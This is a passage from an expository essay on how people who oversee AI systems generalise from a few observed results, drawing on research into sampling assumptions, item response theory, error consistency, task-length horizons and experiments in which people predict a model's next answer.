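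In the other version, somebody picked horses and cows without regard to the property and then checked whether they had it. Horses and cows would have it under either hypothesis, so the probability of "all four" stays at 50%. If the two examples are a horse and a mouse, the narrow hypothesis is false and the probability of "all four" rises to 100% in either version.

| Examples seen, all with the property | "All four" if drawn from animals that have it | "All four" if picked without regard to it |
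|---|---|---|
| Horse | 33% | 50% |
| Horse, cow | 20% | 50% |
| Horse, cow, horse | 11% | 50% |
| Horse, mouse | 100% | 100% |

Psychologists call the first arrangement strong sampling and the second weak sampling. A sampling assumption is a belief about which one applies. Diversity helps under both, making a difference of 80 percentage points under strong sampling and 50 under weak sampling.

The column for strong sampling also shows why more examples can justify less generalising. If all four animals had the property, seeing only horses and cows would become less likely with each new example. People in the experiments by Medin and colleagues reasoned this way when they were less willing to generalise from three kinds of bear than from one. Later researchers reversed the effect by leading people to think that nobody had selected the examples.

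*The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) extends a model by Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) and shows how strong the effect can be with realistic numbers. The model includes six groups of animals that might have a property, among them the 36 species of canine, about 4,000 species of placental mammal and 5,000 species of mammal in all. Suppose dogs and wolves are known to have the property. Under weak sampling, the three groups that contain both animals remain equally likely, at one in three each. Under strong sampling, these examples are nearly 20,000 times more probable if only canines have the property than if all mammals do, so the probability that all mammals have it falls to about 1 in 20,000. If the examples are dogs and koalas instead, only the group of all mammals fits, under either kind of sampling.

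They then tested whether people reason this way. They showed 184 American adults lists of three living things that shared an invented property, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how likely it was that a whole category had it. Some lists were diverse (such as dogs, rats and whales) and others weren't (such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels). Half the participants read that someone had chosen the examples to illustrate the variety of things with the property. The other half read that a student had opened a book at random pages and noted the first three living things they came across. To make the second story believable, the researchers mixed in odd lists such as chickens, condors and coconuts, and most of these lists included something that lacked the property.

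Diverse lists got higher average ratings than lists of similar animals (5.08 against 4.48). As the model predicts, this gap was smaller among people who believed the examples came from random pages, and they generalised further overall than people who thought someone had chosen the examples (5.23 against 4.33 on average). The two groups' ratings differed mostly on the lists of similar animals. About 30% of the people who thought someone had chosen the examples showed little or no diversity effect, so the effect varied considerably between people.

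One weakness in the design is that the first group's instructions said the examples illustrated variety, which may have prompted people to attend to variety as well as telling them how the examples were selected. Still, this hint can't easily explain why the other group generalised further from lists of similar animals, a result the model predicts.

In most earlier experiments on diversity, participants weren't told how the examples were selected, yet the effect was still strong. Hayes and colleagues infer that most adults assume by default that someone has chosen the examples for them. They cite a study in which five-year-olds took account of diversity when the examples came from an expert but not a novice, while adults did so in both cases.

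That default suits a classroom better than an office. The five requests the manager watched were the ones that came in that morning, and the system could have failed any of them, so her evidence is closer to weak sampling. If three had been letters, she would have had no reason to conclude that the system could handle only letters. A supplier's list of successes is closer to strong sampling, so the absence of invoices from it would be a warning.

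### When people ignore the selection

People don't always take selection into account, even when told about it. Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, a page on a popular psychology website, describes an experiment by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980), who gave people a story about a woman on welfare. They told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, others that she was atypical, and a third group nothing. The story shifted opinions of welfare recipients in general, whether readers had been told she was typical or atypical. In the same researchers' second study, people watched an interview with a prison guard who came across as either humane or brutal, and they generalised to other guards even when told he was unusual.

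On the Bayesian account, the second group of readers made a clear mistake. If an editor picked the woman because she was unlike other people on welfare, her story is about as likely to appear whether most recipients resemble her or hardly any do, so it should have barely changed their opinions. *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* attributes such mistakes to a general inability to understand and correct for how a sample reached them, which lets any bias in the sample pass into people's judgements.

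Hayes and colleagues' participants, by contrast, did adjust, possibly because the experimenters worked harder to get the message across. Hamill and colleagues gave a label once, next to a vivid story, whereas Hayes and colleagues added the lists with coconuts to their cover story because earlier work had found that a cover story alone was less effective. Even a plain statement that the examples come from the cases with the property doesn't guarantee the right inference. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people favoured the narrower hypothesis more often after such a statement, but not consistently.

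People can account for how examples were selected, but they often don't unless something in the examples keeps reminding them. A "selected results" line on a slide is probably not enough of a reminder.

### Is varied evidence always better?

Philosophers of science recommended diverse evidence well before psychologists studied it. The variety-of-evidence thesis, often traced to Carl Hempel, holds that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal. A scientist who finds the same value for a constant in three different kinds of experiment has a better case than one who ran the same experiment three times.

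The usual Bayesian defence of varied evidence is that it rules out more of the alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. If a horse and a mouse both have a property, together they undermine the hypothesis that only large animals have it. On this view, examples need to differ in ways that distinguish the remaining hypotheses. Suppose the manager's main worry is that the system miscounts days. She would learn much more from two similar-looking deposit calculations, for tenancies that ended in February and March, than from a letter in Polish and a poem in English, which are more varied but don't test day counting.

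People can also give diverse evidence too little weight, as they did when they preferred deer to rhinos as extra evidence about weasels. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors (2020) discuss a similar case in *Category-based induction in conceptual spaces*, where adding blue whales to German shepherds does little to strengthen an inference about moles. They take this as a sign that diverse evidence helps only up to a point. That may be how people reason, but it is hard to defend as sound reasoning, because a property that dogs and blue whales share probably belongs to nearly all mammals, including moles.

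Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann raised a more serious objection in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). They showed that when sources may be unreliable, two reports from one source can confirm a hypothesis more than two reports from independent sources.

Suppose the manager can't read Polish and thinks there is a 50% chance that the system translates it well. She asks colleagues to check two translations. Each colleague has a 20% chance of knowing Polish. One who knows it will approve the translations if the system is good and reject them if it isn't. One who doesn't will guess, approving each translation with a probability of 20%. Both translations come back approved.

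- If one colleague checked both, the probability of two approvals is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.232, if the system is good. It is 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.032, if the system is bad. The chance that it is good rises to 88%.
- If two colleagues checked one each, the probabilities are (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)², or about 0.130, and (0.8 × 0.2)², or about 0.026. The chance rises only to 84%.

The single colleague provides stronger evidence because someone who guesses would rarely approve twice in a row. Her two approvals therefore raise the chance that she knows Polish from 20% to 76%, which gives her word more weight. With two colleagues, each has approved only once.

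The philosopher François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources often have a steady bias rather than guessing afresh each time. Suppose that 20% of the colleagues who know no Polish approve everything and the rest reject everything. A second approval from the same person then adds nothing, and the chance that the system is good stays at 69%. Approvals from two different colleagues still raise it to 84%, so varied sources again give stronger support. But Claveau also found that, when sources are partly independent, more independence sometimes gives weaker support. Bovens and Hartmann's conclusion therefore holds in a limited form.

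In an office, the size of the bias matters more than these exceptions. A reviewer who doesn't know the answer is more likely to approve the work than to decide at random, and a second reviewer is worth having to guard against that kind of error. Still, the exceptions show that more varied evidence isn't always better, because the value of variety depends on how the evidence might be misleading.

### Why no habit suits every property

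In 1955 Nelson Goodman gave the best-known argument that no pattern of generalising can be right for every property. An object is "grue" if it is green and is examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and is not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. This evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second claim implies that every emerald not examined before that date is blue. Goodman called properties such as green "projectible", meaning that examples of them support conclusions about new cases.

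*A Bayesian Primer on the Grue Problem* analyzes the puzzle in terms of probability. In those terms, the "green" and "grue" hypotheses both predict the observed emeralds perfectly, so their likelihoods are equal and any preference for "green" must come from the prior. Goodman's own answer was that people project "entrenched" properties, meaning those they have successfully projected before. Heit observes that people are quite systematic about which properties they treat this way, even if nobody has fully explained why they should be.

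An AI system's results have the same problem. Suppose a result is "juneright" if it is correct and dates from before 1 June, or wrong and dates from then or later. All five of the manager's results are correct and date from before 1 June, so they are all juneright too. The property seems contrived until one learns that the supplier will replace the underlying model on 1 June. Her reason for expecting correct answers in July has to come from what she knows about the supplier and its new model, because the five results fit both properties equally well.

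Even ordinary properties require different ways of generalising. Kemp and Tenenbaum show this by building four priors, each arranging the same seven animals differently. If cheetahs have a property, the animal most likely to share it depends on the property.

| Property | What arranges the animals | Best guess after cheetahs |
|---|---|---|
| Has a certain enzyme in its blood | Family tree | Lions |
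| Needs about 15 g of sodium a week | Closeness in body weight | Gazelles |
| Is heavy enough to set off most pit traps | Body weight above a cut-off | Giraffes |
| Carries the disease leptospirosis | Which animals eat which | Hyenas |

The first two cases count as reasoning from similarity, though they use different kinds of similarity. In the last two, similarity misleads. Someone who used the family tree to reason about the disease would be applying a good habit to the wrong property. No prior for one of these properties is better in general than a prior for another, and each is sound only where the world has the structure it assumes.

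An overseer who assumes an ability model puts "the system gets it right" in the third row, but that statement belongs in the first row if the system is good at some families of task and bad at others.

### The ability model

A pit trap catches any animal that weighs enough, so a trap that catches a cheetah will also catch a giraffe. The ability model similarly compares a system's ability with a task's difficulty, but the result is a probability of success.

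Designers of school examinations use this model, under the name of item response theory, to estimate a pupil's ability from a set of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the probability that someone with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p(θ, δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The logistic function gives a 50% chance of success when ability equals difficulty, an 88% chance when ability is two units higher, and a 12% chance when it is two units lower.

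*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) uses a more general model to describe how people judge AI systems. The model assumes that more ability never lowers the chance of success and that more difficulty never raises it. It also assumes the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that a success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and a failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

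For example, suppose a strong agent solves 98% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, while a weak agent solves 80% and 10%. The strong agent is only 1.2 times as likely as the weak one to solve an easy task, but 7 times as likely to solve a hard one. The weak agent is 10 times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy task, but only 3 times as likely to fail a hard one. An overseer who starts with even odds on which kind she has should reason as follows:

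- After a failure on an easy task, the chance that the agent is strong is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20), or 9%.
- After a success on a hard task, it is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10), or 88%.

These are large changes of opinion from one result, and they are correct if the assumptions hold.

If success is unrelated to how hard people find a task, the strong agent might solve 84% of tasks of every kind and the weak agent 45%. These rates match the earlier overall averages if half the tasks are easy. The probability that the agent is strong is then 23% after a failure and 65% after a success, whichever kind of task it was.

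| Observed result | Chance of "strong" if human difficulty matters | Chance of "strong" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 9% | 23% |
| Failure on a hard task | 25% | 23% |
| Success on an easy task | 55% | 65% |
| Success on a hard task | 88% | 65% |

An overseer who uses the middle column when the right-hand one is correct will overreact to failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones. Her predictions about the next task will be even further off. After one failure on an easy task, she will give the system a 15% chance of succeeding on a hard one, when the correct figure is 54%. After one success on a hard task, she will give it a 96% chance on an easy one, instead of 70%. The second mistake is more dangerous because it makes checking the easy work seem unnecessary.

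Her mistake here is to use the human scale of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux keep this separate from the ability model itself, and write the difficulty that a person perceives for the AI system as a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × (human difficulty) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the projection of human difficulty, which means expecting a system to find hard what people find hard. If a task has a difficulty of 60 for people and 20 for the system, someone with a λ of 0.5 will estimate its difficulty for the system as 40.

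Such a mixture can be a reasonable response to ignorance. Dreyfuss and Raux derive it by modeling a person who has only a vague impression of how hard a task is for the system and supplements it with what she knows about people. This improves her guesses if the tasks that are hard for people are usually hard for the system too. Otherwise it makes her a worse judge of the system, even though the same knowledge helps her judge junior colleagues.

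The ability model also implies that if one agent is better than another at any task, it is at least as good at all of them, which is false if one is better at law and the other at arithmetic. Guessing is another problem for the model. If a four-option multiple-choice question is too hard for both agents, each will be right about a quarter of the time, so a correct answer hardly distinguishes them. Success on the hardest questions is therefore weaker evidence of ability than success on moderately hard ones.

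### Why success seems to reveal more than failure

In related work on how people judge one another, Reeder and Brewer (1979) proposed that people think a skilled person can perform well or badly, since anyone may be tired or not trying, but an unskilled person can only perform badly. A success is then stronger evidence of skill than a failure is of its absence. They suggested that people judge morality the other way round. A dishonest person may often behave honestly when it suits him, but an honest person doesn't steal, so one theft outweighs many honest acts.

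For ability, the belief is reasonable if the task is hard. Suppose a skilled junior gets a difficult deposit right 60% of the time and an unskilled one 2% of the time. From even odds, one success raises the chance that the junior is skilled to 97%, while one failure lowers it only to 29%. The asymmetry reverses for easy tasks. In the worked example above, failing an easy task moved the estimate from 50% to 9%, while succeeding moved it only to 55%.

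It also depends on weak systems having no easy way to succeed. A weak system might get the deposit right by repeating the correct sum from the tenant's letter. If a weak system succeeds this way 30% of the time, a success raises the chance that the system is a strong one to only 67%, and a failure lowers it to 36%. The success is then hardly more informative than the failure, and the manager has to read the letter to know whether it stated the sum.

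## Measurements of where AI systems err

An overseer who predicts success by comparing a system's ability with a task's difficulty has to decide whether to use the difficulty for people or for AI systems. If AI systems fail the same tasks that people do, the lettings manager can rely on what she learned from training juniors. Measurements so far show that difficulty for people predicts AI errors, but only loosely, and that systems still fail some tasks that almost anyone can do.

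### Agreement beyond chance

One way to compare an AI system's errors with people's is to give both the same tasks and see whether they fail the same ones. Counting how often they agree is misleading, because two agents that are usually right will usually agree. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured error consistency, which is how much more often two agents succeed or fail on the same items than expected by chance.

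Suppose a junior and an AI system each get 90% of tasks right, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the tasks and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the general formulas are:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

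If the two in fact agree on 84% of the tasks, their error consistency is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. A score of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, 1 means that they fail exactly the same tasks, and a negative score means that they tend to fail different ones. With 100 tasks and ten failures each, the possible scores include these:

| Tasks that both fail | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
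|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.11 |
| 6 | 92% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

A consistency of 0.11 means that the junior fails two of the ten tasks the system fails, compared with one expected by chance. An office with only 100 tasks to compare couldn't distinguish this overlap from chance, since two agents with unrelated errors would share at least two failures about 26% of the time.

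Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to the image-recognition networks of the time. People and networks sorted altered pictures of everyday objects, such as line drawings and silhouettes, into 16 categories. The people agreed with one another well beyond chance about which pictures were hard, and the networks agreed with one another even more. But the consistency between people and networks was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

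Those networks are long out of date, but AI systems still share errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of them wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice as many as expected by chance. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an overseer shouldn't treat a second model's agreement as an independent check.

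An AI system may have low error consistency with people because it has difficulty with different things than people do, or because its errors are random. For example, a system that has the same 10% chance of failing every task will have an error consistency of about zero with everyone.

### How well human difficulty predicts errors

In the *Nature* paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested several generations of language models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models did better on tasks that people find easy, but they made errors at every level of difficulty, so an overseer could not have trusted all their answers even on the easiest tasks. The newer models avoided fewer questions than the older ones and more often gave plausible but wrong answers, and people who checked the answers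 missed many of the errors.

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested newer and much more capable models on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance examination. Hundreds of thousands of candidates sit this exam each year, so the difficulty of each question for humans is known very precisely. That difficulty explained 27% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy when the models answered without extended reasoning (a correlation of roughly 0.5), and 18% when they reasoned at length (roughly 0.4). Someone who knew the candidates' results could make better guesses about the models, but would often be wrong about a particular question.

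Overseers rarely have such statistics and must judge difficulty themselves. The examiners had also judged it, by making each question worth three or four points. These points explained only 15% of the variation without extended reasoning and 5% with it. A two-value scale is coarse, so these figures probably understate what the examiners knew. Still, a manager's sense of which office tasks are hard is likely to be a worse guide to where an AI will err than her staff's actual failure rates.

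The link between human difficulty and model error also depends on the model. When weaker models reasoned at length, their error rates rose roughly in step with the candidates'. The strongest models' error rates rose by less than 0.4 percentage points for each point of human difficulty, partly because they made so few errors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, or about two wrong answers out of 339.

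Models with similar scores can have very different weaknesses. Park and colleagues counted the questions on which a model did worse than the candidates. Extended reasoning reduced that number most on the hardest questions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more on the easy ones for the earlier Sonnet 4. But it also made Qwen3-VL-32B go from usually right to usually wrong on 11 of 204 questions that fewer than 60% of candidates got wrong.

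### Easy questions that models still fail

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, at Google, wrote new questions and kept those that people could solve without expertise and that at least one of five leading models had failed at least once in four tries. The questions form 136 families of four close variants.

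The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions were grouped into families of four variants, and a model passed a family only if it got all four right on repeated tries. These five models passed an average of 85.8% of the families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with just over 92%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). All five reached 100% on a measure that required only one success in four tries, so they had the ability to answer.

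The two sets of scores also show that the errors cluster. If a model answers each variant four times, it must get all 16 answers right to pass a family. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would pass only 61% of the families. The best models passed far more, so their errors must have been concentrated in a minority of families. An overseer who sees a failure therefore has good reason to distrust the model on very similar requests, as the similarity effect would lead her to do.

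Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31%) or miscounted objects (23%). Only 316 of the 544 questions included a picture, so the models were at least about twice as likely to go wrong on a question with a picture as on one without. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text. The lettings manager would probably predict errors better by asking whether a job involves photographs than whether a junior would find it hard.

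She can't use these scores to estimate how often a system will fail in her office, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that models had failed. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a system will fail in use. Zhao illustrates the difference with an old study of large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running, so a program could contain many such faults and still be very reliable.

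The failure rate in use depends on how often each kind of task comes up:

failure rate = sum over kinds of task of (share of requests × failure rate on that kind)

Suppose a system fails on 10% of photographs and 0.5% of typed documents. In an office where photographs make up 2% of requests, it will fail on about 0.7% of all requests. In an office that mostly inspects properties, where photographs make up 40% of requests, the same system will fail on 4.3%. Even if the managers of both offices report their experience accurately, the first manager's praise could mislead the second.

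A system may succeed and fail at tasks of the same kind, so sorting tasks into kinds doesn't always help. *BrainBench* (2026) contains 100 trick questions designed to be trivially easy for people, although its creators did not formally test them on people. Eight Claude and GPT models all answered the same ten questions correctly every time, but none ever answered three others correctly. At least one category, about actions that defeat their own purpose, included questions from both groups. Someone who had seen a few successes in that category would have had no warning of the failures. Researchers use the term "jagged performance" for successes and failures that lie close together among tasks that people see as alike.

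### How long a task takes people

The best evidence that AI systems fail more often on tasks people find harder comes from longer tasks. The evaluation group METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same ones. The longer a task takes people, the less often the agents succeed. METR summarises an agent's ability as its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) gives METR's figures as four minutes for GPT-4 and 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, which is 240 times as long.

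METR's method is a form of the ability model, with the logarithm of human working time as the measure of difficulty. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the agent's time horizon, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues found that, for leading models since GPT-4, the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a fifth of its time horizon. That makes *b* about 0.86. An agent with a horizon of 16 hours would then have these chances:

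| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

On this curve, the agent still fails about one in 50 of the ten-minute tasks. How long a job takes a person is a useful guide to which jobs need the most checking, but it can't show that a job needs no checking. These failure rates are also averages over METR's tasks, and an office's ten-minute tasks may be quite different.

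The shape of the curve may help explain why agents fail. The philosopher Toby Ord observed that agents' results fitted a model in which a task consists of many steps and a single uncorrected error ruins it. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, it completes *n* steps with probability *q*ⁿ. The risk of failure is then the same in every hour of work, and the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, divided by the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32. Mineault and colleagues found a ratio of about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Mythos; the ratio for people is 0.04.

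A lower ratio means that the risk of failure per hour falls as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues think people achieve this largely by noticing their mistakes and changing course, and that the later stages of training have taught models to do so to some extent. As a counterexample, they describe asking three leading models to build an app for practising chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models could code a board with draggable pieces, which a novice programmer might struggle to do, but they often supplied impossible positions. The models could have checked the positions with a chess library that the app already used.

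The ratio could also arise because agents are better at some kinds of task than others. Suppose an agent makes a fatal error, on average, once in 100 hours of work in half of its tasks and once in five hours in the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% for tasks of about 2.4 hours and to 50% for tasks of about 11.2 hours, a ratio of 0.21. The longer tasks it completes come mostly from the half it is good at, so its risk of failure per hour appears to fall as tasks get longer. An overseer of such an agent would learn more from finding out which half a task belongs to than from finding out how long it takes.

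### Rare answers and small changes of wording

Some features of a task affect AI systems but make little difference to people. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a language model should do better on common tasks and common answers because it learns by predicting text. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet by a fixed amount. A person would follow the same steps whatever the message was. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely English sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

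In 2024 McCoy and colleagues retested the idea on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of familiar tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letters of words instead of the first. But it was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the task or answer was common. The effect may be smaller in current models. Where it persists, the manager should be more wary of an odd deposit amount under an unusual lease than of an ordinary one, even if a junior could work out either in the same few minutes.

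Small changes in a request can also affect whether a model follows it. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 541 prompts with instructions such as a minimum number of words, and made ten related versions of each by rewording it, adding another requirement or changing a detail such as the number of words. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it followed all ten versions in only about 78% of cases, a relative drop of 18.3%. If errors were independent and accuracy were the same on every version, that share would have been about 66%, so these errors cluster as well. In a pilot test with a smaller model, changing a limit from 600 to 610 words caused many new failures.

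Scores on the original prompts did not always predict this kind of reliability. Google's Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th on the original prompts but seventh when a model had to follow all ten versions of each prompt. A manager who tries only one wording of each request might therefore choose the less reliable of two systems.

People also fail some simple questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a test in which 70 people answered short everyday problems, such as where Chicago is if you face it and then turn right. Later in the test, they retried problems they had got wrong. Their second answers were moderately consistent with their first, more so for some kinds of problem than others, so their errors weren't all lapses of attention. Before the manager concludes that a system is erratic, she might check how her staff handle the same requests.

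### Random slips and wrong rules

An overseer can learn more from a failure if she knows whether it would happen again. Suppose two systems each fail on 10% of an office's requests. One always fails on the same requests, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any request each time. If the overseer repeats a failed request, the first system will fail again and the second will probably succeed. She can therefore learn which requests to avoid only from the first system's failures.

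In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions at least 30 times to measure how consistent the models' errors were. They divided each model's error into a consistent part (bias) and a part that varies from run to run (variance). They studied four kinds of model, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

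Even on the same question, a model's longer attempts were more erratic than its shorter ones, although about as accurate on average. So while harder questions usually involve longer reasoning, difficulty alone doesn't explain why longer reasoning goes with more erratic errors. Among models of the Qwen3 family, the larger ones made more consistent errors than the smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest. These models are no longer the strongest. If newer ones behave the same way, a failure on a long job will be a poorer guide to how the model will do on the next similar job than a failure on a short one.

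Consistent errors may come from a wrong rule, as when a junior employee misunderstands how notice periods work. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules behind wrong answers to grid puzzles like those Beger and colleagues used. They started with a short program that solves a puzzle correctly, had a language model propose small edits, and kept any edited program that produced exactly the wrong answer a person or model had given. They found a matching program for about half of the wrong answers they considered from people, and about half of those from models.

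The programs suggest that people and models make similar kinds of mistake. Both tended to use rules that were simpler than the correct one or that fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to pick the rarest object, but some people seem to have picked the rightmost one, which worked for the first two examples but not the third. Reasoning effort predicted how far the models oversimplified. People and models may not fail on the same puzzles, though, and a program that reproduces an answer may not reflect how a person or model reached it. But the manager's experience with juniors may help her recognise a system's mistakes even when it doesn't help her predict where they will occur.

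### Uneven competence in a small trained network

Researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires of a large model, or whether the model carries them out. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (October 2026), Tsiokos studied small networks on an artificial game in which all the correct steps are known. Each round has a board with four weights distributed among five slots, but only the total weight in slot 1 matters. A total of 12 or less switches a hidden mode off, a total of 24 or more switches it on, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. When the mode is off, the next board has a 50% chance of a low total in slot 1 and a 25% chance of a high one. When it is on, these chances are reversed.

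Tsiokos trained networks to predict the next board without giving them the totals, then tested whether a simple classifier could work out each total from a network's internal activity. The classifier succeeded 97% to 98% of the time for slot 1, but only 5% to 10% for the other slots. The networks had learned little of the arithmetic beyond what prediction required. An overseer who saw only good predictions might assume that such a network could add up any slot.

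The networks' average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences of boards their predictions were wrong by about 25 percentage points, as much as if they had mistaken "on" for "off". When Tsiokos checked every possible board, he found that the networks mostly misread boards whose slot-1 total was close to 12 or 24. Totals of 12 and 13 look much alike, but only 12 switches the mode off. Tenancy law has similar cut-offs, such as the last day for serving a notice, and a system could handle hundreds of ordinary dates correctly without having learned exactly where the cut-off falls.

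Nobody yet knows whether large models become uneven in this way. Even in the small networks, missing arithmetic explained only part of the problem, because some wrong predictions remained when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals. With those totals, the networks misread at most two boards if each possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 if the totals came as ordinary numbers.

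## Experiments in which people predict an AI system's next answer

Hardly any overseers have measurements like these for the systems they use, so they predict the next result from the ones they have seen and from what they already believe about AI. Researchers have recorded such predictions in several experiments, and they often know how the system actually did, so they can see where people's expectations go wrong.

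### What people conclude from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports one of the largest of these experiments. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. The survey didn't name any particular model.

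In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, seeing the AI system's answer to one question did not change most people's predictions about the other. Vafa and colleagues wanted more cases in which it did, so they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would have this effect, and mostly used the pairs it picked. Because of this selection, the 18,972 examples they collected overstate how often people generalise from one question to another.

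BERT predicted fairly well from the text of the two questions whether people would change their minds. It reached an AUC of 0.81 on new pairs, which means it would rank a pair that changed people's beliefs above one that did not 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler method that used only whether the model had answered correctly reached 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. The increase from 0.60 to 0.69 is what a similarity effect would produce. BERT's further advantage suggests that people also see connections between tasks, such as between chemistry and metabolism. But the test pairs came from the two extremes of BERT's earlier predictions, so it would probably do worse on ordinary pairs.

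Errors changed people's minds more often than successes did. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 0.46 chance that a person would revise an estimate after an error, compared with 0.32 after a success. These figures don't measure how much people revise their estimates. The difference makes sense if people mostly expect the AI system to succeed, because an error would then surprise them more.

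The difficulty of the question also mattered. BERT predicted that a correct answer to a simple question about colours would not change people's expectations about a hard chemistry question, but that a wrong answer probably would. One participant gave a similar reason: "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Someone who assumes an ability model would reason this way.

Vafa and colleagues also found cases in which these inferences failed. Seeing a correct answer to an economics problem made people more confident that the AI system would get a basic calculation right, but Meta's Llama-2 70B answered the economics problem correctly and still got the calculation wrong. In another case, it correctly answered which footballer was playing where after a series of swaps, then failed a problem so nearly identical that no overseer could have foreseen the failure by comparing the two.

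In a small side study, participants predicted how well people and language models would answer questions about school chemistry and logic. When participants were more confident that a person would answer correctly, that person usually did better, but the relationship was less clear for language models. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, so this comparison needs repeating on a larger scale.

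### When people choose the questions

These expectations matter because they determine what work people give to a system. An ordinary test uses a fixed list of questions, but users choose their own. Vafa and colleagues therefore define human-deployed performance as a system's average success on the questions people choose to give it:

human-deployed performance = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here *f* is the system and *x* is a question. The term h(x | f) is the share of the system's work made up of that question, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the system answers it correctly and 0 if not. The sum runs over all questions. The shares depend on the system because people decide what to ask it after seeing some of what it can do.

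As a result, a system that is at least as good as another on every question can score lower. In Vafa and colleagues' example, one system can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a user has 100 problems of each type. She sees that the first system can only do arithmetic and gives it only the arithmetic problems, and it gets all 100 right. She sees the second solve some multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do any mathematics and gives it all 300 problems. It gets 200 right, or 67%.

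She still has twice as many correct answers as before, along with 100 wrong ones. If each wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, she would have been better off with the weaker system.

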